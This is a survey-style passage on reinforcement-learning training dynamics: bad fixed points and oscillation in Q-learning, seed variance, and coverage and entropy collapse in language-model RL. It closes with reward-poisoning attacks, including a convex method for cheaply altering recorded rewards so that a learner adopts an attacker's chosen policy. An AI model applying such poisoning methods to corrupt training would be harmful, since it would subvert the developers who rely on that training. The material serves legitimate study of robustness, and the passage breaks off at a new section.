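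### Three problems that differ only in the order of rewards

Learning can also go wrong while the values stay bounded, which is harder to notice than divergence. In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) constructed three small problems where this happens.

The agent starts in state A, where it makes its only choice. It goes left through B and then D, or right through C and then E, and then the episode ends. The first move gives no reward, and the agent receives rewards when it leaves the later states. In all three problems, the rewards total 0 on the left path and 2 on the right. The learner cannot distinguish B from E, or C from D, so it assigns a single value to each pair.

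The algorithm, approximate policy iteration, repeats two steps. It fits the values as closely as possible to the true returns of the current policy, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Then it switches to whichever move has the higher estimated value. There is no noise and no bootstrapping. If the current policy goes right with probability $p$, the fitted values are

$$\hat v(B) = (1-p)\,v(B) + p\,v(E), \qquad \hat v(C) = p\,v(C) + (1-p)\,v(D),$$

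where $v$ is the true value.

| Left path pays | Right path pays | $\hat v(B)$ | $\hat v(C)$ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then +1 | −1, then +3 | $3p$ | $1+p$ | The policy alternates forever |
| +1, then −1 | +3, then −1 | $-p$ | $3p-1$ | Left if $p \le 1/4$, otherwise right |
| +1, then −1 | −1, then +3 | $3p$ | $3p-1$ | Always left |

In the first problem, a policy that always goes left gives B and D their true values, 0 and 1. C shares its value with D, so going right appears to be worth 1, and the policy switches to going right. This gives C and E their true values, 2 and 3. B shares its value with E, so going left appears to be worth 3, and the policy switches back. If the first policy is random, the next one goes left when $p$ is above 1/2 and right when $p$ is below 1/2.

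In the second problem, each policy leads to value estimates that favor keeping it. Under the left policy, B has a value of 0 and C appears to be worth −1. Under the right policy, C has a value of 2 and B appears to be worth −1. The policy the algorithm keeps depends only on whether the first policy goes right more than a quarter of the time.

The only fixed point of the third problem is the worse policy. The estimate for B exceeds the estimate for C by 1 for every value of $p$, so even a learner that starts with the best policy abandons it after one round. The remaining combination, −1 then +1 on the left and +3 then −1 on the right, always leads to the better policy. The order of the rewards therefore determines the outcome even though it doesn't affect any policy's return, and an attacker could exploit this by shifting rewards in time.

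All of this happens because the algorithm fits values only in states the current policy visits, then relies on its estimates for other states too. States on the other path have no weight in the fit, so their estimated values are whatever the shared parameters imply. This problem does not show up in the fitting error, which is exactly zero for both deterministic policies because the values are correct in every state the policy visits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists convergence to suboptimal policies "without diagnostic indication" among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning.

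REINFORCE does not have this problem. The expected return in all three examples is $2p$, so following its gradient always makes going right more likely. Policy-gradient methods can have suboptimal local optima when the policy class is restricted, but on average they never move away from the best policy in the class. Young and Sutton point out that this guarantee does not hold for actor-critic methods, which replace observed returns in the policy gradient with learned values.

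They checked this with 30 runs each of Q-learning and two actor-critic methods. On the first problem, Q-learning oscillated, while the actor-critic methods settled on a random policy under which B and C had about the same value. When the values come from full returns, B and C are equal at $p = 1/2$, where the return is 1. On the second problem, all three methods had two end points, though a few runs of the actor-critic method with bootstrapping seemed to reach neither. On the third, every method consistently ended at the worse policy. Q-learning moved towards the better policy at first, then away from it as its values became more accurate.

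Young and Sutton also trained small DQN networks on similar problems with no shared states, where the network had to learn which states to treat alike. With four hidden units, the networks learned good policies on all three problems, though very slowly on the third. With two hidden units, the networks again oscillated on the first problem. On the second, many runs approached the worse policy but all eventually escaped it, and Young and Sutton do not know whether DQN does this in general. On the third, 23 of 30 runs ended with values that favoured the worse policy, and the other 7 oscillated.

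More capacity therefore helped. An Atari game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, and the networks that play it can have over a million parameters, so results on Atari may not show how often this failure would occur in a world too large for the network.

### Regions, landmarks and borders

Oscillation puzzled theorists for a long time because the standard tool for analysing such algorithms does not apply to it. That tool replaces many small noisy updates with a smooth flow described by a differential equation. But a greedy policy changes abruptly when two actions swap rank, and the average update jumps with it. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, replaced the equation with a differential inclusion, which allows more than one direction of movement at a point.

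They study learners whose Q-values are linear in the parameters and whose exploration is $\epsilon$-greedy, meaning that the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the greedy one otherwise. The parameter space then divides into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within the region of policy $\pi$, the average movement is linear:

$$\dot\theta = b_\pi - A_\pi \theta.$$

If the learner kept that policy forever, it would normally settle at the point $A_\pi^{-1} b_\pi$, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the policy's landmark. If the landmark lies inside that policy's region, it is a stable fixed point. If it lies in another region, the learner crosses a border on the way, its policy changes, and it heads for a different landmark.

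The three reward-order problems show how this works if the algorithm makes small updates instead of refitting completely. We can plot the learner's position as the point $(\hat v(B), \hat v(C))$. The greedy policy goes left where $\hat v(B)$ is larger and right where $\hat v(C)$ is larger.

- In the second problem the landmarks are $(0,-1)$ for left and $(-1,2)$ for right. Each is in its own region, so both are stable.
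- In the third they are $(0,-1)$ and $(3,2)$. Both are in the left region, so every run ends at the left policy.
- In the first they are $(0,1)$ for left and $(3,2)$ for right. Each is in the other's region.

In this last case the movement on each side points across the border, so the learner reaches the border and cannot leave it. It then slides along the border to $(1.5, 1.5)$, where the two movements, $(-1.5,-0.5)$ and $(1.5,0.5)$, cancel. Neither movement is zero, so a differential equation has no resting point there. The differential inclusion does, because at a border it permits any weighted average of the movements on either side. With shrinking step sizes the values converge to this point, but the greedy policy keeps switching between left and right, which is called chattering.

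Gopalan and Thoppe's main theorem covers Q-learning and the related algorithm SARSA. It assumes shrinking step sizes, a policy that keeps returning to every state, and a condition on the matrices $A_\pi$ that keeps the parameters bounded. Each run then converges to a set in which a solution of the differential inclusion can remain indefinitely, such as a landmark, a sliding point or a cycle. Different runs can converge to different sets. The condition on $A_\pi$ always holds for SARSA but may not hold for Q-learning, in which case the theorem covers only the runs that stay bounded.

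They also ran a linear version of DQN three times on a problem with two states and two actions. The learner could represent $Q^*$ exactly, and every run started from the same parameters, with a greedy policy that was already optimal. One run converged to the optimal values, one converged to a suboptimal policy, and one ended up alternating between two suboptimal policies. The analysis accounts for all three. Two of the four landmarks lie in their own regions, and there is one stable sliding point. A fourth candidate is unstable, so noise eventually dislodges a run that reaches it. (They leave out the formal proof that there are no others.)

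Someone who knew the problem, the algorithm and the starting point exactly could list these three outcomes in advance, but which one a run reaches depends on the random samples it draws. In another of their problems, every run converges to the same place, where the greedy policy is the worst of the four deterministic policies.

### When the right answer is available

In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) show that a second fixed point can arise even when the chosen approximation can represent $Q^*$. Their problem has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1, with $\gamma = 0.75$ and costs instead of rewards. The estimate is a weighted sum, $\theta_1 Q^* + \theta_2 Q'$, where $Q'$ is the correct Q-function for a different set of costs.

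The best policy always takes action 1. The policy that is greedy for $Q'$ takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and for those two choices the real costs and the alternative costs are equal. A learner that follows this policy therefore pays exactly what $Q'$ predicts. The two sets of costs differ only for the choices it never makes: action 1 in state 0 really costs 1.03, but $Q'$ assumes 4.49. The mistake costs a good deal. Their costs and transition probabilities give a total discounted cost from state 0 of 6.56 under this policy, compared with 2.92 under the best one. (The paper prints 3.56 for the first figure, apparently a misprint.)

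A little exploration does not remove the second fixed point. Taking a fully random action one step in a thousand moves it only slightly, from $(0,1)$ to about $(0.008, 0.994)$, and it stays stable. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from one starting point, which they chose so that about half the runs would reach each of two outcomes. They suggest doing several runs and keeping the best policy. Gradient descent on the squared Bellman error does not help either, because the error has two local minima in the same problem.

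Completely random behaviour removes the bad fixed point here, and every run then converges to $Q^*$. But this does not work in general. In a one-parameter problem that Mehta and Meyn also analyse, a learner that explores in a fixed random way may have no fixed point, or may diverge from some starting points.

Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, found other odd effects of exploration. A problem with one state, two actions and rewards of 0.5 and 0.48 has no solution, one solution or several, depending on $\epsilon$. In another problem, the only solution for $\epsilon$ below about 0.1 gives the wrong policy. Above that value, a second solution gives the optimal policy, but it is unstable, so Q-learning cannot converge to it.

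Errors in fitting can create extra fixed points too. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studies a popular variant of Q-learning that uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to value it. In the paper's example, an agent can earn 1.1 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by moving away for good. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these choices are worth 110 and 100. Ren and colleagues added random errors of up to 1 to every fitted value to imitate imperfect network training.

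| Value of the first state | Chance of choosing to stay |
|---|---|
| 100.16 | 62.2% |
| 101.16 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

All three rows are fixed points of the average update. In the first, the agent leaves so often that staying is worth hardly more than leaving, and the errors are large enough that the agent keeps confusing the two. Ren and colleagues compare the two poor fixed points to saddle points, because they may delay learning without stopping it permanently. Whether ordinary Q-learning can have several fixed points under the same kind of error is an open question.

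### What theory guarantees for linear Q-learning

Linear Q-learning can learn from its own exploration without diverging, which researchers long doubted, if the agent chooses actions by a softmax whose temperature rises with the size of the parameters, with some random actions added. Choosing actions this way breaks the feedback loop to which *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mainly attributes the instability, in which growing parameters make the policy greedier and a greedier policy exploits the errors that made them grow. Meyn proved in 2024 that the parameters then stay bounded without any change to the update rule. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, added a rate at which they approach the bounded set.

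Bounded parameters can still converge to the wrong values or fail to converge. Mehta and Meyn's problem with two fixed points uses this same kind of exploration. They could prove convergence only for a learner with one parameter, and even then different runs may reach different fixed points. With two parameters, the known theory does not rule out a run whose parameters cycle forever.

Lim and Lee give two conditions under which linear Q-learning has a unique fixed point and converges to it. First, the policy that collects the data must stay fixed during training. Second, in the matrix that governs the average update, each diagonal entry must be negative, and its magnitude must exceed the combined magnitudes of the other entries in its row. Tabular Q-learning always meets this second condition, but it becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows. A large enough penalty on the parameters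 enforces it but also moves the fixed point. The policy at a unique fixed point may still be suboptimal.

They also compared Q-learning with approximate value iteration, which refits the values completely before computing new targets, much as DQN would if it trained to the end between refreshes of its target network. In one of their problems only Q-learning converges, and in another only value iteration does. The refresh frequency can therefore determine whether training converges.

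Carvalho and colleagues changed the target by looking $n$ steps ahead and trying every action at each step, so the learner's own estimate enters the target with a weight of $\gamma^n$ instead of $\gamma$. For large enough $n$ there is a unique fixed point, which approaches the best available approximation of $Q^*$ as $n$ grows. In the $\omega$ and $2\omega$ problem their proof requires $n = 12$, but $n = 4$ was enough in their runs, as it was in Baird's example. The method needs a simulator, and with several actions the number of sequences to try grows exponentially with $n$. The proof also assumes that the distribution of the data never changes.

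### What theory guarantees for neural networks

Xu and Gu proved that Q-learning with a deep network approaches $Q^*$, up to the error of the best approximation available, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates. The proof requires a very wide network and an algorithm that pulls the weights back whenever an update takes them too far from their random starting values. Over such a small range, a very wide network is almost linear in its weights, so the problem is close to the linear case. A fixed policy must collect the data, and that policy must satisfy a further condition relating it to the greedy policy. Under these assumptions there is only one fixed point, but they exclude the feedback between values and behaviour that causes the problems in the small examples.

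Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) restore that feedback in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*. They analyze a version of DQN with a target network, stored experience and $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, and do not require the network to be extremely wide. They prove that the distance to the optimal weights shrinks by a constant factor between refreshes of the target network, down to an error that falls with the square root of the amount of stored data.

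In exchange, the initial weights must already be close to the optimal ones. More exploration widens the range of starting weights that the proof covers but slows convergence, so Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend starting with a large $\epsilon$ and reducing it. When a reviewer objected that the condition on the starting point was demanding, they replied that the objective has "countless local minima" and that no better assumption was available for deep networks. They also assume that stored samples are independent and that the network can represent $Q^*$ exactly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) singles out the second of these assumptions as the notable one. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* relaxes the first, giving guarantees for data in which the dependence between samples fades over time.

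Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the effect of exploration on the Atari game Pong, using a variant of DQN. Without exploration, scores rose fastest at first but ended lowest and varied most. Reducing $\epsilon$ gradually from 1 to 0.01 gave the best results. This agrees with the theory, although such an experiment cannot show whether the initial weights were as close to the optimal weights as the proof requires. This uncertainty also makes it harder to predict the effect of poisoned rewards. If an attacker changes which Q-values are correct, the optimal weights move, and the same initial weights may no longer be close enough to them.

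## How repeatable training is in practice

Two runs of the same training program can end with the same parameters, the same behaviour or only the same score. Identical parameters give identical behaviour, and identical behaviour gives the same expected score, but the reverse does not hold. Two walking robots can earn the same reward with different gaits. Two networks can also behave identically with different parameters. For example, suppose a policy's action in state $s$ is

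$$v_1 \tanh(w_1 s) + v_2 \tanh(w_2 s).$$

The weights $w = (1,-1)$ and $v = (1,-1)$ give the action $2\tanh(s)$. Swapping the two units gives $w = (-1,1)$ and $v = (-1,1)$, a different point in parameter space that defines the same policy.

An attacker who only wants to lower the return needs to predict the agent's score, but one who wants a particular target policy needs to predict its behaviour, which is harder.

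### Seeds and scores in simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed significantly in a statistical test ($t = -9.09$, $p = 0.0016$). A comparison of two equally good algorithms, with five runs each, could therefore show a significant difference by chance.

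The paper shows only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the experiment proves that this can happen but not how often. But small samples were normal at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

The spread depends heavily on the task and the algorithm. The table shows Henderson and colleagues' average returns, with 95% confidence ranges. DDPG trains a policy and a Q-value network together.

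| Simulated robot | DDPG | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (901 to 2,174) | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183) | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361) |

Details that seem minor mattered as much as random seeds. Three published implementations of TRPO, with the same network shape, had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Henderson and colleagues also multiplied all the rewards by a constant. This doesn't change the best policy, but DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah when the constant was below 0.01. An attacker who could only shrink the rewards might ruin such a run.

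Training again with the same seed does not always produce the same parameters. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined such sources of randomness one at a time. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which trained a language model to interpret time series, fixed the seed but did not force the processor to use deterministic operations. It cautions that a new run on another system may not produce identical weights.

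### The surrogate and the true reward

None of these score differences reveals what happened inside the runs. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, looked at the steps that PPO and TRPO take. In each round, these methods maximise the new policy's expected advantage on the latest batch of data, as a surrogate for its return:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}\,\hat A(s,a)\right].$$

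Here $\pi_0$ is the policy that collected the batch and $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage. Since the visited states stay fixed, the surrogate becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from $\pi_0$.

On a simulated humanoid, the surrogate objective and the true reward had roughly the same shape early in training. Later, with batches of the usual size, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. Using several orders of magnitude more data largely fixed this for TRPO, but PPO's steps still consistently lowered the true reward, so sampling noise cannot be the whole explanation.

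The gradient estimates were poor too. Ilyas and colleagues compared estimates from about 2,000 state-action pairs, a typical batch, with a reference gradient from ten million. The similarity was low, fell as training went on, and was sometimes zero or negative. On another task, the network that estimates state values was off by about 50%, although it fitted its own training targets well. The agents still kept improving, and Ilyas and colleagues could not explain why such rough estimates were enough.

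The true reward landscape looked jagged when estimated from a few episodes and fairly smooth when estimated from many. If returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 1,000, and two neighbouring policies differ by 10 in expected return, then running each policy for 20 episodes gives a standard error of 316 on the measured difference. Reducing that error to 10 takes 20,000 episodes per policy. A plot made from few episodes can therefore show many peaks and pits that the true landscape does not have.

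### Good policies one update away from failure

Some roughness remains in the return landscape even without sampling noise. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used deterministic policies in deterministic simulators and always began from the same state, so each parameter setting had exactly one return. This may be why its landscapes look rougher than those of Ilyas and colleagues, who averaged over many episodes with random actions. Wang and colleagues argued that this kind of averaging smooths out fine detail in chaotic systems.

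Rahn and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with 20 runs each of PPO, TD3 and SAC, and collected 600 policies from these runs. Starting from each policy, they tried 1,000 different single updates, each using a different batch of data, and measured the return after each one. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of these updates cut the return to less than half of its most common value.

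Policies with the same average return could differ greatly in stability. Two policies for a one-legged hopping robot earned similar returns, but one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update, while the other hopped upright and was very stable.

Rahn and colleagues found that the failures were sudden. Successful and failing policies from the same neighbourhood earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. A walking robot then fell over, which ended the episode. HalfCheetah got stuck earning very little, though it sometimes recovered. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) reports a similar sensitivity in imitation learning, where the reward swung widely while the training loss varied by less than 1% of its range.

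Rahn and colleagues also moved the parameters in a straight line from one policy to another and measured the return along the way. The return almost never collapsed between policies from the same run, even when more than 100,000 updates separated them, but it collapsed much more often between policies from different runs. They conjecture that each run stays in one basin and specialises in one family of behaviours.

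That is plausible, but a collapse on a straight line is weak evidence of separate basins. In the two-unit example, the original weights and the swapped ones give the same policy, but halfway between them all the weights are zero, so the policy does nothing. A curved path might also avoid the collapse, as in Zeng and colleagues' connected sets of policies.

### Making policies less fragile

Rahn and colleagues found that rejecting updates that worsen the lowest returns in a policy's neighbourhood makes the policy more stable within 40 steps. But testing each proposed update requires many further trial updates and simulations. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tried a method that needs less computation. They had PPO's critic, the part that estimates values, predict the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, and penalised states whose predicted distribution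 had heavy tails.

The table shows the standard deviation of returns after one more update, averaged over ten seeds. The second column gives the correlation between the critic's values and the actual returns under ordinary PPO.

| Simulated robot | Critic's correlation with returns | PPO | Rejecting updates | Penalising heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 196 |
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 77 |
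| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 413 |

Final returns stayed comparable. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps where the critic tracks returns poorly, which would explain why it backfired on HalfCheetah. The evidence for this is thin, because Ant and Hopper have nearly the same correlation, yet the spread fell by 27% on one and 75% on the other. A narrow spread after one update also doesn't mean that runs with different seeds end with the same behaviour.

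Critics can mislead in other ways. In *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) trained four versions of an actor-critic method to steady a simulated spacecraft. Slower-moving targets and other stabilisers made the critic's error smaller and smoother, but all four versions failed because they pushed the controls close to their limits, leaving no spare torque to correct the spacecraft's attitude. In the basic version, the critic's errors were small in commonly visited states and very large in extreme ones. Similarly, the values in Young and Sutton's examples were exact wherever the policy went and wrong elsewhere.

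Liu, Guo and Gill attribute the failures to an actor landscape that is steep in one direction and almost flat in another. They inferred this from two-dimensional slices of the parameter space on one task. No version succeeded, so they could not check whether a successful run would have looked different.

Another approach is to search for policies that tolerate changes to their weights. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with evolution strategies in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*. Evolution strategies test many randomly altered copies of a network and move its weights towards the copies that did best. To measure tolerance, the researchers shifted each layer's weights in a random direction by a fraction $\epsilon$ of the layer's size. The width of a policy's neighbourhood is the $\epsilon$ at which half of the altered policies no longer solve the task.

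Evolution strategies found wider neighbourhoods than PPO in every setting where width was measured. PPO's neighbourhoods were just as narrow along the directions of its own updates. The greater width fits how evolution strategies work, since they maximise the average return of the altered copies, which favours broad hills over narrow peaks, just as noise in the actions does. This is a disadvantage on HalfCheetah, where good policies are finely tuned and the reinforcement-learning methods reached higher returns.

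The altered policies in a wide neighbourhood may all solve the task, yet further training could lead them to different policies, so a wide neighbourhood need not be a large basin of attraction. A wide neighbourhood also does not guarantee that the policy adapts when the task changes. When Nisioti and colleagues repeatedly reversed the controls of MountainCar, where a car must climb out of a valley, both PPO and evolution strategies kept to the first version they had solved. Only a genetic algorithm, which maintains a varied population of policies, fully learned both versions.

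### How training can lose the best answers

A pretrained language model starts reinforcement learning with many useful abilities, and training can make some of them almost inaccessible. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this with the model's coverage,

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\,|\,x)}\right],$$

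where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of best answers to prompt $x$. This is the average number of answers one has to sample before a best one appears, so smaller is better.

They constructed problems with a single prompt on which the original model gives a best answer at least one time in six. Sampling 26 answers would find one more than 99% of the time. Yet before REINFORCE comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward for good, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ grows to

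$$\exp\!\big(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\big),$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the order of". The number of updates is at least proportional to this value divided by $\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The gradients are exact and each answer has its own score, so neither noise nor shared parameters are to blame. While the best answer is disappearing, the expected reward rises steadily.

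A second-best answer that is more common than the best one can gain score faster, which can make the best answer less likely, as in Mei and colleagues' three-action problem. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the model gives them with probabilities 1/6, 0.7 and 2/15. Per unit of learning rate, a softmax gradient step raises the best answer's score by 0.034. That is less than the probability-weighted average rise of 0.042, so the best answer loses probability even though the expected reward goes up.

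The usual safeguard is to penalize the policy for moving away from the original model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Huang and colleagues prove that the collapse can happen even with this penalty. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty has little effect until the best answer is already extremely rare.

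Their remedy is to use a strong penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the latest policy. The exact solution to each penalised problem is a natural policy gradient step, with the answer's reward in place of the Q-value. A weaker penalty gives a larger step size. Such a step never lowers the probability of a best answer, because that answer has the highest reward. Practical algorithms only approximate these solutions, but Huang and colleagues proved that several of them converge when the policy is a softmax over fixed features.

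The theorem describes a severe slowdown that does not involve a local optimum. It applies to constructed problems, but Huang and colleagues also expect coverage collapse in practical training.

### Entropy falls, but it predicts little by itself

Experimenters more often track entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Entropy differs from coverage, because a model that chooses at random among a hundred wrong answers has high entropy but no coverage. A model that always gives the best answer has perfect coverage even though its entropy is zero.

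Entropy usually falls during RLVR. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the entropy of both prompts and responses decreased, and that larger drops went with worse calibration (the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well). *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that updates with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same problem, reduced entropy strongly in the first 50 steps and had little net effect on it afterwards.

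If performance depended on entropy in a fixed way, one could use these early measurements to predict a run's final performance. *No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes a formula of this kind from Cui and colleagues: $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, where $R$ is performance, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Under this formula, performance reaches its maximum, $b - a$, when entropy falls to zero.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that two runs with different batch sizes had nearly identical entropy at each step, but the run with larger batches did much better on other tests. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether reducing entropy helps or hurts.

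Rising entropy can also be a bad sign. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), every collapse in reward came with increasing entropy. Suppressing the updates that raised entropy made training more stable, while suppressing those that lowered it hastened collapse in runs that were prone to it. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that common remedies for falling entropy can cause this opposite failure, so an entropy bonus tuned to keep entropy from falling may make it rise too far.

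A model with low entropy gives repeatable answers, which is different from repeatable training. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) took a prover trained with reinforcement learning and tested it three times on the same prompts. The number of problems it solved varied by about 1.5, compared with 6.7 for a prover trained on examples. All three tests used the same trained model, so they do not show whether a second training run would produce the same proofs.

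### Seeds in language-model training

Repeated training runs on language models have mostly given similar scores. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of an agent with 35 billion parameters solved 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8% of the tasks. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.45 percentage points across three GRPO runs, for models of both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The amount of variation also depends on the benchmark. In *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), the scores of a model trained on images and text with two seeds varied much more on a geometry benchmark than on the average of its other tests.

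These results look far more repeatable than Henderson's robot results, but their seeds change less. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a small model to locate items on a computer screen, the seed determines which 8,000 prompts the run uses, their order, and the random choices in the model's answers. All three runs started from the same weights, and their accuracy differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. When a robot controller is trained from scratch, each run usually starts from different weights.

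The starting checkpoint can matter more than the seed. *WinDOM* also reports that a policy given too much supervised training before reinforcement learning did not recover with more steps.

Three runs are also too few to detect rare outcomes. If one run in five ended somewhere very different, three runs would miss it 51% of the time. Even if scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.5 measured from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.26 to 3.1.

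Here too, models with similar scores can behave differently. *QLPO* (2026) repeated GRPO training on a 7-billion-parameter model three times. The average accuracy was 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but the standard deviation of the average response length was 12% of its mean, so some of the models wrote considerably longer answers than others.

### Predictable learning curves

The strongest evidence of regularity comes from very large runs. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the success rate on mathematics problems depends on the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. They fitted the curve

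$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, $R_0$ is the initial success rate and $A$ is the ceiling. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ determines how quickly it makes the rest. With $B = 1.7$, a run has made 76% of its gain by twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 98% by ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used to predict the next 50,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the measured success rate levelled off near 0.65. In three separate, smaller runs of the same recipe, the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, fitted badly, predicting a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data.

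A predictable ceiling can still be lower than the best achievable performance. Khatri and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with different recipes, and reached different ceilings. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The program that generated answers and the one that updated the weights had been computing slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which distorted the updates. More precise arithmetic would therefore have improved a run that levelled off at 0.52, even if that run might have looked stuck in a local optimum.

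The forecasts also work only for stable recipes. Khatri and colleagues' initial recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers exceeded the length limit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such curves fit closely. Their predictions were reliable in mathematics up to twice the amount of computation used for fitting, but more variable in coding and planning. A close fit is not very surprising for a curve that rises smoothly, so the predictions are the better test.

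These curves predict an average success rate, which Khatri and colleagues measured on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 answers to each. Two models could have the same average while solving different problems or using different methods. The fits also use data from the run itself, usually after the first 1,500 GPU-hours. If someone altered the rewards later, a forecast based on the earlier data would describe how the run would have gone without the attack.

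## When the result of poisoned rewards can be calculated

If a learner is certain to find the best policy for the rewards it receives, an attacker can calculate the result of altering them. The attacker only needs to work out which rewards make the target policy the best one, and can ignore the course of training.

### The cheapest change of rewards

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, solved this problem for a learner that trains on stored data. The learner averages the recorded rewards for each state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded moves, and solves the resulting MDP exactly. The attacker can change only the recorded rewards, and wants to change them as little as possible. The altered rewards have to satisfy two conditions:

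$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{x} \hat P(x|s,a)\, V(x),$$

$$V(s) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every non-target action } a.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the Q-value of the target policy's action in state $s$, and $x$ runs over the possible next states. $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ are the learner's estimates from the altered data, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin that the attacker chooses. The first condition is the Bellman equation with the target action in place of the maximum over actions. The second condition makes the target action the maximum, so the replacement is harmless. Without the maximum, both conditions are linear in the unknown rewards and Q-values. The attacker's problem is therefore convex, and standard software finds the cheapest attack. (This concerns the attacker's search over rewards. The learner's objective can still be non-convex.)

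A solution always exists if the data contain every action in every state. The attacker can choose a Q-value of $\varepsilon$ for each target action and zero for all others, then calculate the rewards that produce these values, which are $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for target actions and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ for the rest.

In one of their examples, an agent in either of two states earns 1 for staying and 0 for moving, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Staying has a Q-value of 10 and moving has a Q-value of 9. To make the agent always move, with a margin of 1, the attack that changes the rewards least swaps them, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. Ma and colleagues also bound the size of such an attack in advance. If $G$ is the largest amount by which a target action's original Q-value falls short of the best other action's, plus the margin, then the attack's largest change to any single reward must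 be between $\tfrac12(1-\gamma)G$ and $\tfrac12(1+\gamma)G$. In the example, $G$ is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 1.9, and the attack changes each reward by 1.

Ma and colleagues also attacked a linear-quadratic controller that had learned from 400 recorded steps to drive a simulated vehicle to the origin. Altering the rewards by 0.6% of their overall size sent the vehicle to a point one unit away. The attacker has less freedom here, because the target policy must be optimal for some quadratic cost. The exact attack problem was hard to solve, so they solved a stricter convex version, and a smaller change to the rewards may achieve the same result.

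### Changing the transitions as well

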